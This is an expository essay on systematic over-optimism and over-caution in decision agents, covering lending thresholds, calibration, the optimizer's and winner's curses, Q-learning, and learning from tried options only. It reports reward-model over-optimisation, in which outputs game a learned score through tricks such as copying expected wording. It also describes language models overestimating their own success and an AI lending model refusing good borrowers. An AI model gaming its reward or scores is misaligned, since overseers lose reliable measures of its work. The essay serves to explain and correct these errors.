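# Systematic over-optimism and over-caution in data-driven decision agents, and how human oversight can correct them

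## What it means for a decision system to be too optimistic or too cautious

A data-driven decision agent uses data to estimate the results of possible actions, then chooses or recommends one. Banks use these agents to approve loans, shops use them to order stock, and advertisers use them to bid for space on web pages. They range from regression formulas with a dozen inputs to large language models that work through long tasks with little supervision. When a bank's agent handles a loan application, it estimates how likely the applicant is to default and then chooses whether to lend, and either step can go wrong even when the other works correctly.

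Directional bias is error in the same direction across many decisions. An agent is over-optimistic when it consistently expects better results than occur or takes more risk than its organisation's objective warrants. It is over-cautious when it consistently expects worse results than would occur or passes up opportunities that the objective favours.

Both definitions judge a system against the organisation's objective. A venture fund that loses money on most of its investments can still be taking the right amount of risk, provided its few winners cover the losses. We can therefore learn little about whether a system is too optimistic or too cautious from counting bad outcomes alone. We also need to know what the gains and losses are worth, which is easiest to see with a loan.

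### The loan example

A lender offers loans of a single size. A loan that the borrower repays earns 10, and a default loses 90. If the probability of default is p, the expected value of lending is

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p.

Refusing earns nothing, so lending pays whenever p is below 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. This is the action threshold, the probability at which acting becomes better than not acting. In general, it equals the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. With these numbers, each percentage point of default risk reduces the value of a loan by 1.

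*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with an early version of this rule for clinical decisions, and names Elkan's overview as the standard account in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan stated the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. For the lender, a false alarm means turning away a good borrower (cost 10) and a miss means lending to a bad one (cost 90), so the threshold is again 10%.

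An agent that understates every default probability by 3 percentage points lends to borrowers with a true risk of up to 13%, because it estimates their risk at 10% or less. A loan at 13% has an expected value of −3. An agent that overstates every default probability by 3 points rejects everyone whose true risk is above 7%, and it forgoes an expected gain of about 3 on a borrower just above that level. Both agents make the same decision on applicants at 2% or 40%, so the errors do harm only near the threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* similarly finds that medical treatment decisions are most sensitive to bad risk estimates near the treatment threshold.

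Suppose 20,000 people apply, spread evenly over default probabilities from 0 to 20%. An unbiased agent makes 10,000 loans, with an expected profit of 50,000. The over-optimistic agent makes 13,000 loans and the over-cautious one makes 7,000, but the expected profit is 45,500 for both, a shortfall of 4,500. The shortfall grows faster than the bias. Doubling the bias to 6 points quadruples the shortfall to 18,000, because there are twice as many wrong decisions and each costs twice as much on average.

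The default rates of the three loan books are 6.5% for the over-optimistic agent, 5% for the unbiased one and 3.5% for the over-cautious one. A manager who looked only at defaults would judge the over-cautious agent to be the best.

Random error can't be corrected by shifting an agent's scores up or down. An agent whose estimates are equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low also makes wrong decisions near the threshold, but its estimates are right on average, so it needs better data to improve. However, when an agent picks the highest of many noisy estimates, random error becomes directional, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

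### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of an agent's estimates. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 8 in 100 of the borrowers an agent scores at an 8% risk of default should default. Discrimination is the ability to rank good cases above bad ones, regardless of calibration. Here, that means giving borrowers who will repay a lower probability of default than those who won't.

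Suppose there are three groups of 100 loan applicants, in which 4, 8 and 12 people will default. Four agents each estimate the default rate of every group and lend to those they estimate at below 10%.

| Agent | Score, group A (4 default) | Score, group B (8 default) | Score, group C (12 default) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Lends to | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4% | 8% | 12% | Yes | Yes | A, B | 800 |
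| Overstates risk | 7% | 11% | 15% | No | Yes | A | 600 |
| Understates risk | 1% | 5% | 9% | No | Yes | A, B, C | 600 |
| Same score for all | 8% | 8% | 8% | Yes | No | A, B, C | 600 |

The agents that overstate and understate risk rank the groups just as well as the accurate agent does, so any measure based only on ranking gives all three the same score. The agent that assigns everyone an 8% risk of default is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help identify who will default.

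The usual ranking measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example of how little it can reveal. Two models predict the ten-year risk of heart disease in British patients. In a validation study of 2 million people, a model called QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. Its rival, NICE Framingham, overstated risk and had an AUC of 0.776, so on ranking alone it was very slightly the better model. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 men in every 1,000 for treatment and NICE Framingham 206. (Overstated risk makes a lender do less and a doctor do more, so the direction of the bias has to be read off the action.)

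Despite this, Van Calster and colleagues report that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. This still seems to be true. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, finds that machine-learning studies leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

The simplest calibration test compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. It detects scores that are too high or too low across the board, but it can miss errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too low for safe applicants and too high for risky ones. Statisticians check for this with the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when scores are too extreme. According to Van Calster and colleagues, overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its data along with the pattern, typically produces a slope below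 1.

With scores of that kind, whether the lender's agent lends too much or too little depends on the applicants' average risk. If the average is 20%, applicants near the 10% threshold are among the safer ones, so the model understates their risk and the agent lends too much. If the average is 5%, applicants near the threshold are among the riskier ones, so the model overstates their risk and the agent lends too little.

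### Overconfidence is something else

People often call an over-optimistic system "overconfident", but Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three meanings of that word in the psychological literature. Overestimation is thinking one did better, or will do better, than the facts support. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Overprecision is excessive certainty, such as giving too narrow a range of likely values. Only overestimation matches over-optimism. In the research they review, people overestimate their performance on hard tasks but underestimate it on easy ones.

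Forecasters can be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average and still be much too sure of their forecasts. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied 14,800 forecasts of one-year stock market returns by chief financial officers. The forecasts were unbiased, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found that executives' ranges, which should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, contained it 36% of the time.

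Language models have the same fault on estimation puzzles. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that when models gave ranges around order-of-magnitude estimates, the share of ranges that contained the true value levelled off well below the stated confidence. This result alone doesn't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

The distinction is less clear for yes-or-no events, where the estimate is a single probability with no range around it. Moore and Healy note that in two-option quizzes, too much certainty can't be separated from too high an opinion of one's answers. In lending, excess certainty appears as scores too close to 0 or 100%, and it becomes over-optimism or over-caution only when the scores are compared with the threshold, as just described.

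### Beliefs and preferences

Two agents refuse the same borrower, whose true risk is 7%. The first refuses because it estimates the risk at 11%. The second correctly estimates the risk at 7%, but refuses because its designers made it count the loss of 90 as 150, which lowers its threshold to 10/160, or 6.25%. In decision theory, the first agent has pessimistic beliefs and the second has risk-averse preferences. "Belief" here means only the probability an agent assigns, and "preference" means only the weight it gives to gains and losses.

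An agent can have optimistic beliefs and cautious preferences at the same time. For example, an agent might understate default risk by 3 percentage points and also count the loss of 90 as 240. It then lends only when its estimate of default risk is below 10/250, or 4%, which means the true risk is below 7%. A pessimistic agent that overstates default risk by 3 points but is risk-neutral would approve exactly the same loans.

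They need opposite repairs, though. Suppose a data team corrects the rosy agent's scores, which are too low. The threshold stays at 4%, so the agent now refuses everyone above a true 4%, and its expected profit on the same 20,000 applicants drops from 45,500 to 32,000. The correction makes the results worse because the low scores had been offsetting a bigger error in the choosing step.

Telling such agents apart requires both their stated probabilities and their decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected both in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered language models as recent as GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. An agent that cared only about expected profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. The researchers inferred how each model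 weighed gains against losses from the probability at which it switched from declining to accepting.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, and every model was risk-averse. Claude Sonnet 3.5's predicted success rate stayed too high, but its caution offset this optimism, and it ended up accepting about half the contracts, which was the right share. Some of the models' risk aversion may simply be compliance, since the instructions told them to decline any contract on which they were not confident.

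### Hard cases

A system's caution is justified when its owner fears losses and the objective reflects that fear. For example, suppose a small credit union has thin reserves, and each default does it a further 50 of harm by bringing it closer to breaching its capital rules. A default then costs 140, and the threshold for default risk is 10/150, or about 6.7%, so the system is right to refuse a borrower with a 7% risk.

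This defence can excuse any refusal, because one can always imagine a loss large enough to justify it. Running the formula backwards provides a check. An agent that stops lending at 7% is behaving as though a default cost about 133, and the owner can judge whether that figure is right. The check works only if the probabilities are unbiased, which is a good reason to follow Elkan in estimating them first and then applying the costs explicitly. If someone has inflated the risk scores to be cautious, the owner will find that caution much harder to detect and revise.

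Companies do not always separate caution they prefer from caution caused by a mistaken belief. Upstart, an American firm whose models approve and price loans for banks and investors, received over 30% more applications in the third quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter, but the share it converted into loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the chief executive, David Girouard, said the model had moved quickly on economic warning signs, "I think maybe overreacting", and later described its caution as "a feature, not a bug". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said the company was "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative. He also attributed part of the tightening to sampling error in the model's calibration, which would make that part a mistaken belief.

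Gu added that the model's "separation", his word for discrimination, was the best it had ever been. But a model can discriminate well and still be over-cautious, as the table above shows. The strong repayment record that Upstart reported does not rule out over-caution either, since an over-cautious lender's loans also perform well.

American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes a Jefferies analyst who found Upstart's explanation "confusing" and out of line with the wider market. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that a shareholder sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had calibrated the model too conservatively. In The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI Related Securities Suit* (2026), a lawyer writes that he was surprised, because he had expected a lender like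 this to get into trouble by being too liberal. Given Gu's remark about sampling error, some of the caution was probably unjustified, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing how the people Upstart turned away would have repaid.

A bold system can also lose money through bad luck. Suppose an agent lends to 100 borrowers, each with a true and correctly estimated default risk of 7%. It expects 7 defaults and a profit of 300. If the defaults are independent, there is about a 9% chance of 11 or more, in which case the batch loses money. Conversely, 100 loans with a true risk of 13% should not be made, yet about 15% of such batches turn a profit. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* makes the general point for medical models that over- and underestimation concern the underlying rates, and a single sample can look bad by chance or look fine despite a bias.

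So a bad quarter is weak evidence of over-optimism, and the size of the losses that led Zillow to close its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, in 2021 does not by itself prove it. A larger sample helps. Over 100 loans, luck moves the default rate by about 2.6 points in either direction, nearly as much as the 3-point bias we want to detect. Over 2,500 loans, it moves the rate by about half a point. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, which means nearly 3,000 loans at a 7% default rate. Even that many may be too few, because the minimum assumes that borrowers default independently, and a recession makes many default at once.

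The last case is an accurate system with the wrong threshold. Many classifiers label a case positive when its probability exceeds 50%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* points out that this threshold is suitable only when both kinds of error cost the same. A lender that used it would approve a borrower with a 40% risk of default, at an expected loss of 30. Even with flawless calibration and discrimination, the system would be far too optimistic in the sense that matters to the lender.

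A threshold can also become wrong even if nobody changes it. If competition cuts the profit on a repaid loan from 10 to 5, the right threshold falls to 5/95, about 5.3%, and an agent that still uses 10% is now too bold.

Engineers can instead search for the cut-off that would have cost least on past cases. The open-source machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a worked example using German credit data. This method can work even with a biased model, since an agent that overstates every risk by 3 points makes the right decisions with a cut-off of 13%. But when the costs change, someone must repeat the search. With calibrated probabilities, the new threshold follows directly from the new costs, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that the cost formula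 depends heavily on accurate probabilities. If the model estimates a 10% risk for a borrower whose true risk is 13%, the agent will wrongly approve the loan even with the correct threshold.

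## Over-optimism from choosing the option with the highest estimate

The lender in the previous section compared each applicant with a fixed threshold. Many agents instead estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, as when a shop's agent picks one of ten promotions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this method produces over-optimism even when every estimate is unbiased.

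### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the figure that an analyst with unlimited time and money would reach. Real analysts have limited time and money, so their estimates contain errors. If these errors average zero for every option, an agent that always takes the first option on its list will get, on average, the value it estimated.

When an agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate has a large positive error, and often both are true. Smith and Winkler call the average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment.

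In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is usually positive, because all three fall below 0 only one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so an agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). We should therefore trust the highest estimate less when we compare more options.

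*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the general result. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best, which may also be A.

1. A's estimate minus A's true value is at least as large as A's estimate minus B's true value, because no option is truly worth more than B.
2. A's estimate minus B's true value is at least as large as B's estimate minus B's true value, because no estimate is higher than A's.
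3. B's estimate minus B's true value averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative. The proof does not require normal or independent errors.

The size of the disappointment depends on how correlated the errors in the estimates are. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. A bad guess makes all the plans look better or all look worse than they are, but it doesn't favor one plan over another.

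Over-optimism is greatest when the options have equal true values. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the agent usually finds it, and luck affects the choice less. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the disappointment figures they first printed were too small. They published corrected figures after a reader pointed out the error (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

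| Separation (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a separation of 1.0, then, the disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the printed figure of 0.22. The authors attribute the mistake to their simulation model without saying what was wrong with it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), by Berman, Zhang and Zhao, contains an identity that suggests an explanation. The gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the chosen option exceeds the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option by the regret, which is the value lost by choosing the wrong option. Here the agent picks the middle option about 22% of the time, losing 1, and the worst option about 5%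 of the time, losing 2. The average regret is therefore 0.32, which equals the difference between 0.54 and 0.22. The printed figures were probably gaps from the best option, but a manager who budgets on the winning estimate will experience the larger gap, from the chosen option.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of how good such options usually are before anyone studies this one. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the formula is

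adjusted estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), with w = t²/(t² + s²).

Here m is the prior mean, t is the standard deviation of true values around that mean, and s is the standard deviation of the error. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose a company's projects are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Project A has an estimate of 10, with a noise standard deviation of 4. The weight on its estimate, w, is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so its adjusted estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0. Project B has an estimate of 8, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Its w is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its adjusted estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. B is therefore the better choice, even though A's original estimate was 2 higher. A would be the better choice only if its original estimate were above 17.

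This works because an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if, for an option with a given true value, it equals that value on average. But when the agent chooses, it has the estimate and not the true value. It therefore needs estimates that are calibrated, in the sense that options with the same estimate have true values that average to that estimate. This is the usual idea of calibration applied to values instead of probabilities. If the prior is correct, the chosen option's true value will on average equal its adjusted estimate, however many options the agent compared.

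A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates the reversal with boxes of gold coins. One box has a nearly exact label of 50. Nine others have labels with random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels chooses the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

### Objections to shrinkage

Ben-Haim asks where the prior in Smith and Winkler's method comes from. Chris Smith (2019), in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, raises the same question about charities that compare very different causes under poorly understood uncertainty. An estimate adjusted with a guessed prior is partly a guess.

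Leaving the estimates alone doesn't avoid the problem, however, because it is equivalent to using the formula with an infinitely large t. That amounts to assuming that a project worth a million is as plausible as one worth 5, which few organisations believe about their own projects.

An organisation can also estimate the prior from a record of similar decisions. Past estimates differ partly because the projects really differed and partly because of noise. If past estimates had a variance of 20 and the noise had a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4), the true values had a variance of about 4, which gives the standard deviation of 2 used above.

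Without such a record, the organisation can still check whether the prior affects the choice. In the example, A overtakes B only if the prior standard deviation is above about 4.6 or the prior mean is above about 7.3. Someone who thinks typical projects are worth between 4 and 6, give or take 2 or 3, should therefore choose B and doesn't need exact numbers. Sometimes the ranking will depend on a prior that nobody can defend, and then Chris Smith's objection stands. Mudd and colleagues (2026), who work on Bayesian corrections for experiments, acknowledge in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

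Another objection, which is correct, is that shrinkage often leaves the decision unchanged. If all the options share one prior and have equally noisy estimates, the formula pulls the estimates towards the same mean by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In simulations of two-option experiments, Berman and colleagues similarly found that using the uncorrected averages worked best for picking the right option.

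The agent often has to decide whether to choose any option at all. Suppose three projects have estimates of 10, 8 and 7, all with noise of 4, and each costs 7. The first estimate, taken at face value, implies a profit of 3. After shrinkage the estimates are 6.0, 5.6 and 5.4. The ranking is the same, but all three are now below cost, so the company should reject them. Rasmusen (1992) argues that managers who reason like this can look overcautious to outsiders because they turn down projects that seem clearly profitable, although the refused project on the borderline would make no profit.

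### Errors that a second sample repeats

An analyst can avoid choosing a prior by using one set of data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. Good luck in the first set doesn't make the winner any more likely to be lucky in the second. This works well for a simple experiment in which each participant gets one of a few treatments.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to over-optimism when an agent uses a predictive model to choose a different action for each person. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated placing refugees in cities under conditions where no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method, which uses a model to predict how people would have fared elsewhere, still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Published studies of real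 refugee placement reported gains of 22–75%.

Splitting the data doesn't solve this, because the error isn't only luck. Suppose a certain kind of worker does badly in one city, but very few such workers ever went there. Engineers usually build models to pull estimates towards an average where data are thin, so the model makes the city look acceptable for them. A second model built in the same way from other data will make the same mistake in the same place. The placement rule sends these workers to the city, and the second model approves. (The pull towards an average is itself a kind of shrinkage, and it does harm here because the average is wrong for these workers.)

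Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two used this kind of evaluation. Their simulation shows that the method can show a gain where none exists, but it does not establish that the published gains are false. After they shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams established gains with a method that did not rely on a predictive model.

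The alternative they recommend for randomised data uses only data from people whose past treatment happened to match what the new rule would have chosen, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was less likely. It requires no predictions about what would have happened otherwise. But when there are many possible actions, few people match, so the estimate becomes very noisy.

### The winner's curse and adverse selection

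The winner's curse in auctions has the same mathematics, but the selection is among bidders. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it. He credits the idea of the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971.

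Suppose three oil companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same amount to each of them. Each company bids its estimate of that value, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner overpays by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 if there are ten companies. Each company made only one estimate, so its own records don't show that the auction selects the highest of several. The rivals' lower estimates are evidence that the winner's was too high, but the winner learns that they were lower only by winning. A company should therefore bid less than its estimate, and allow for a larger error when it has more rivals.

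Automated bidding has the same problem. NextRoll's *The Winner's Curse* (2021) describes the advertising company's own system, which predicts the value of showing an advertisement and bids accordingly. The advertising space it won was consistently worth slightly less than predicted. The system bids more when it overvalues a space, so it wins a disproportionate share of overvalued spaces. NextRoll adds that an undiscovered bug could produce the same pattern.

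Adverse selection can occur whenever another party knows more than the agent and can refuse its offer, even without rivals or a list of options. Suppose a company's agent values a group of houses at 300,000 each and offers that price for each one. Half are worth 290,000 and half 310,000, so the agent's valuation is right on average. The owners know what their houses are worth, so only those whose houses are worth 290,000 accept. The company overpays by 10,000 on every house it buys.

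The company has to estimate what a house is worth given that its owner accepts the offer. Shrinking the valuation towards the average house price would not help, because the valuation is already correct for the group as a whole. If the company offered 290,000, the owners of the cheaper houses might still sell and it would break even. A lender has the same problem if the people who accept its loans are mainly those whom better-informed lenders have refused.

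### The maximum inside Q-learning

Some learning algorithms choose a maximum at every step of their own calculations. Q-learning is a standard method for learning a sequence of actions by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves that action's Q-value towards

reward received + γ × highest Q-value in the next situation,

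where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The highest Q-value is the maximum of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. The program then builds this error into the Q-value of the earlier action. Suppose every situation offers three actions, all truly worth 0, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages about 0.85. With γ at 0.9, the last choice in a sequence adds 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, to the estimated value of the action before it. The choice before that adds another 0.85 to the error carried back from the last one. If the noise never falls, the overestimate builds up to 7.65 over a long sequence. In practice the noise usually falls as the program gathers experience, and the overestimate shrinks with it.

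Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The program keeps two sets of Q-values and updates them from different experiences. One set picks the best-looking action in the next situation, and the other supplies its value. The luck that made an action look best in the first set is absent from the second, so the value is no longer inflated and averages 0 when three actions are all worth 0.

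Using a second set of estimates to value the option picked with the first can introduce a smaller error in the opposite direction. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors in each set have a standard deviation of 1, the program picks the wrong option 27% of the time, and the option it picks is worth 0.68 on average. The second set gives an unbiased estimate of this value, but the best option is worth 1, so the program understates the value of the next situation by 0.32, which equals the regret calculated earlier.

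In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) later applied the idea to neural networks that play Atari video games. They found that the original method overestimated values and that the change improved play in several games. An agent that acts on an overestimate can at least discover its mistake, whereas it may never retry an action it has undervalued.

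### Selection against a learned reward score

Developers of language models often collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest. The score is an estimate of what people would prefer, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is subject to the optimizer's curse.

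Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in an experiment described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised answers against an imperfect copy of it. As the optimised model's answers moved further from the original model's, the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance, then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

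The ordinary optimizer's curse explains why the copy's score is too high, but not why quality falls. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1 and the score adds independent noise of the same size. The best-scoring of 10 answers then averages a score of 2.18 and a true quality of 1.09. With 100 answers, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so quality still improves even though the gap widens.

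Choosing from more answers lowers quality only if the score is especially wrong about some high-scoring answers. Suppose 1 answer in 100 contains a trick that gives it a higher score than any answer without one, but its true quality is −2. Among 10 answers there is a 10% chance of at least one trick, and the chosen answer's average quality is still about 0.8. Among 100 answers the chance rises to 63%, so the average drops to about −0.6.

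*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It describes a real case, reported by Wahi in 2026, that resembles the trick answers. A prompt change raised a score for how well a system's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying their wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

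More human judgements help, but Aouad and colleagues find that the returns diminish quickly. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model as the judge, and recorded the best true score each could achieve. The gains closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is also how the maximum of a growing set of normally distributed values behaves. Under this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance developers let the optimised model move from the original should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

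Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. This would expose tricks that were too rare to appear in the original data. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

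## Over-caution from learning only about the options that were tried

Choosing the highest estimate makes an agent too optimistic about the option it picks. Its estimates of the options it turns down can also be wrong, and those errors tend to last because the agent gets no new results to correct them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either.

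### Why low estimates outlast high ones

Suppose the lender from the first section tests two new groups of customers with 25 loans each. It will keep lending to a group if fewer than 10% of these borrowers default. The true default risk is 8% in group A, where a loan earns 2 on average, and 12% in group B, where a loan loses 2 on average.

There is a 32% chance that three or more of the 25 borrowers in group A default, which puts the observed rate at 12% or higher. The lender then stops lending to a good group and never discovers its mistake. There is also a 41% chance that two or fewer borrowers in group B default, in which case the lender keeps lending to a bad group. But it will discover and correct that mistake, because after another thousand loans the observed rate will be close to 12%. It loses about 2,000 once on those loans, whereas if it wrongly drops group A, it forgoes about 2,000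 on every thousand applicants for as long as it keeps refusing them.

The lender in this example reads its data correctly and has no special fear of losses. Denrell and March showed that repeating whatever has worked so far is enough to make an organisation cautious, though people often attribute such caution to its culture or a dislike of risk. They found that such learning works against risky options and new ones in particular. A risky option is more likely to start with a bad run even if it is good on average, and a new option has so few results that one bad result counts for a lot.

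### Denrell's example

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when a bad impression only reduces the number of later trials instead of ending them. For example, a firm that has had poor experiences with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it can't fill its places with others.

In his example, a learner tries an option whose results follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is not. It then averages all its observations with equal weight. Although every observation is unbiased, the expected value of the final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

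To see why, suppose the first two observations average 1, for a total of 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final figure is 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more observation follows, and the expected final figure is −2/3, or −0.67. An unlucky start has more effect on the final figure because it is averaged with fewer later observations. Lucky and unlucky starts of size 1 are equally common, so their average error is −0.25. The typical start is 0.56 away from zero, which makes the overall average error 0.56 × −0.25, or −0.14.

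Denrell's general formula is

average error = −[σ√k × (h − l)] / [√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²).

Here k is the number of first observations, h and l are the numbers of further observations after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The cut-off between a good and a bad start is c, measured from the true mean.

If h equals l, the error is zero, because the number of observations no longer depends on the results. If the learner takes more observations of options that start badly, so that l is larger than h, the error is positive. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the error grows in size to −0.705, which fits Denrell and March's finding about risky options. Starting with ten observations instead of two reduces it to about −0.05. The last term shrinks the error for options far from the cut-off, since nearly all learners then fall on the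 same side of it and take the same number of observations. A cut-off one standard deviation from the true mean also reduces the error to about −0.05.

The normal distribution and the two fixed sample sizes only simplify the arithmetic. Denrell proves that, whatever the distribution of results, the final average is too low whenever a better start leads to a larger second sample. The same is true of learners that give more weight to recent results. The bias shrinks as observations accumulate, but a learner that rates an option poorly collects observations of it slowly.

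### Learners that allow for sample size

A learner could try to avoid this by trusting small samples less, as a Bayesian learner does when it combines its observations with a prior, using the shrinkage formula from the previous section. Denrell shows that if many such learners each face a different option drawn from the same prior, their beliefs are right on average. This is because a Bayesian learner's current belief is already its best forecast of its next one, so no rule about how many observations to take next can move the average belief up or down.

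Most of the learners nevertheless end up with a belief below the average. Denrell simulated options whose true means had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with the same rule of two observations followed by ten or one. Only half of the options had true means below 0, but 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief when the noise in each observation had a variance of 1, and 57.7% did when it had a variance of 5. The beliefs still average 0 because the positive ones are based on more observations, so the learners hold them with more confidence and they lie further from 0.

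Denrell describes these learners as underestimating, which is true relative to the average option. But the beliefs in this simulation are calibrated, because each learner, given what it has seen, is as likely to overestimate its own option as to underestimate it. The harm comes from the decisions based on those beliefs. Many options with mildly negative estimates are good, and an organisation that drops every option with a negative estimate won't find out which ones. Shrinkage corrects the estimates, but it can't supply the observations needed to identify the good options.

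### Sampling, stopping and choosing

The same agent can be subject to both the hot stove effect and the optimizer's curse, which push its estimates in opposite directions. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) works out when each one applies. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. An option's sample mean is the average of its results so far.

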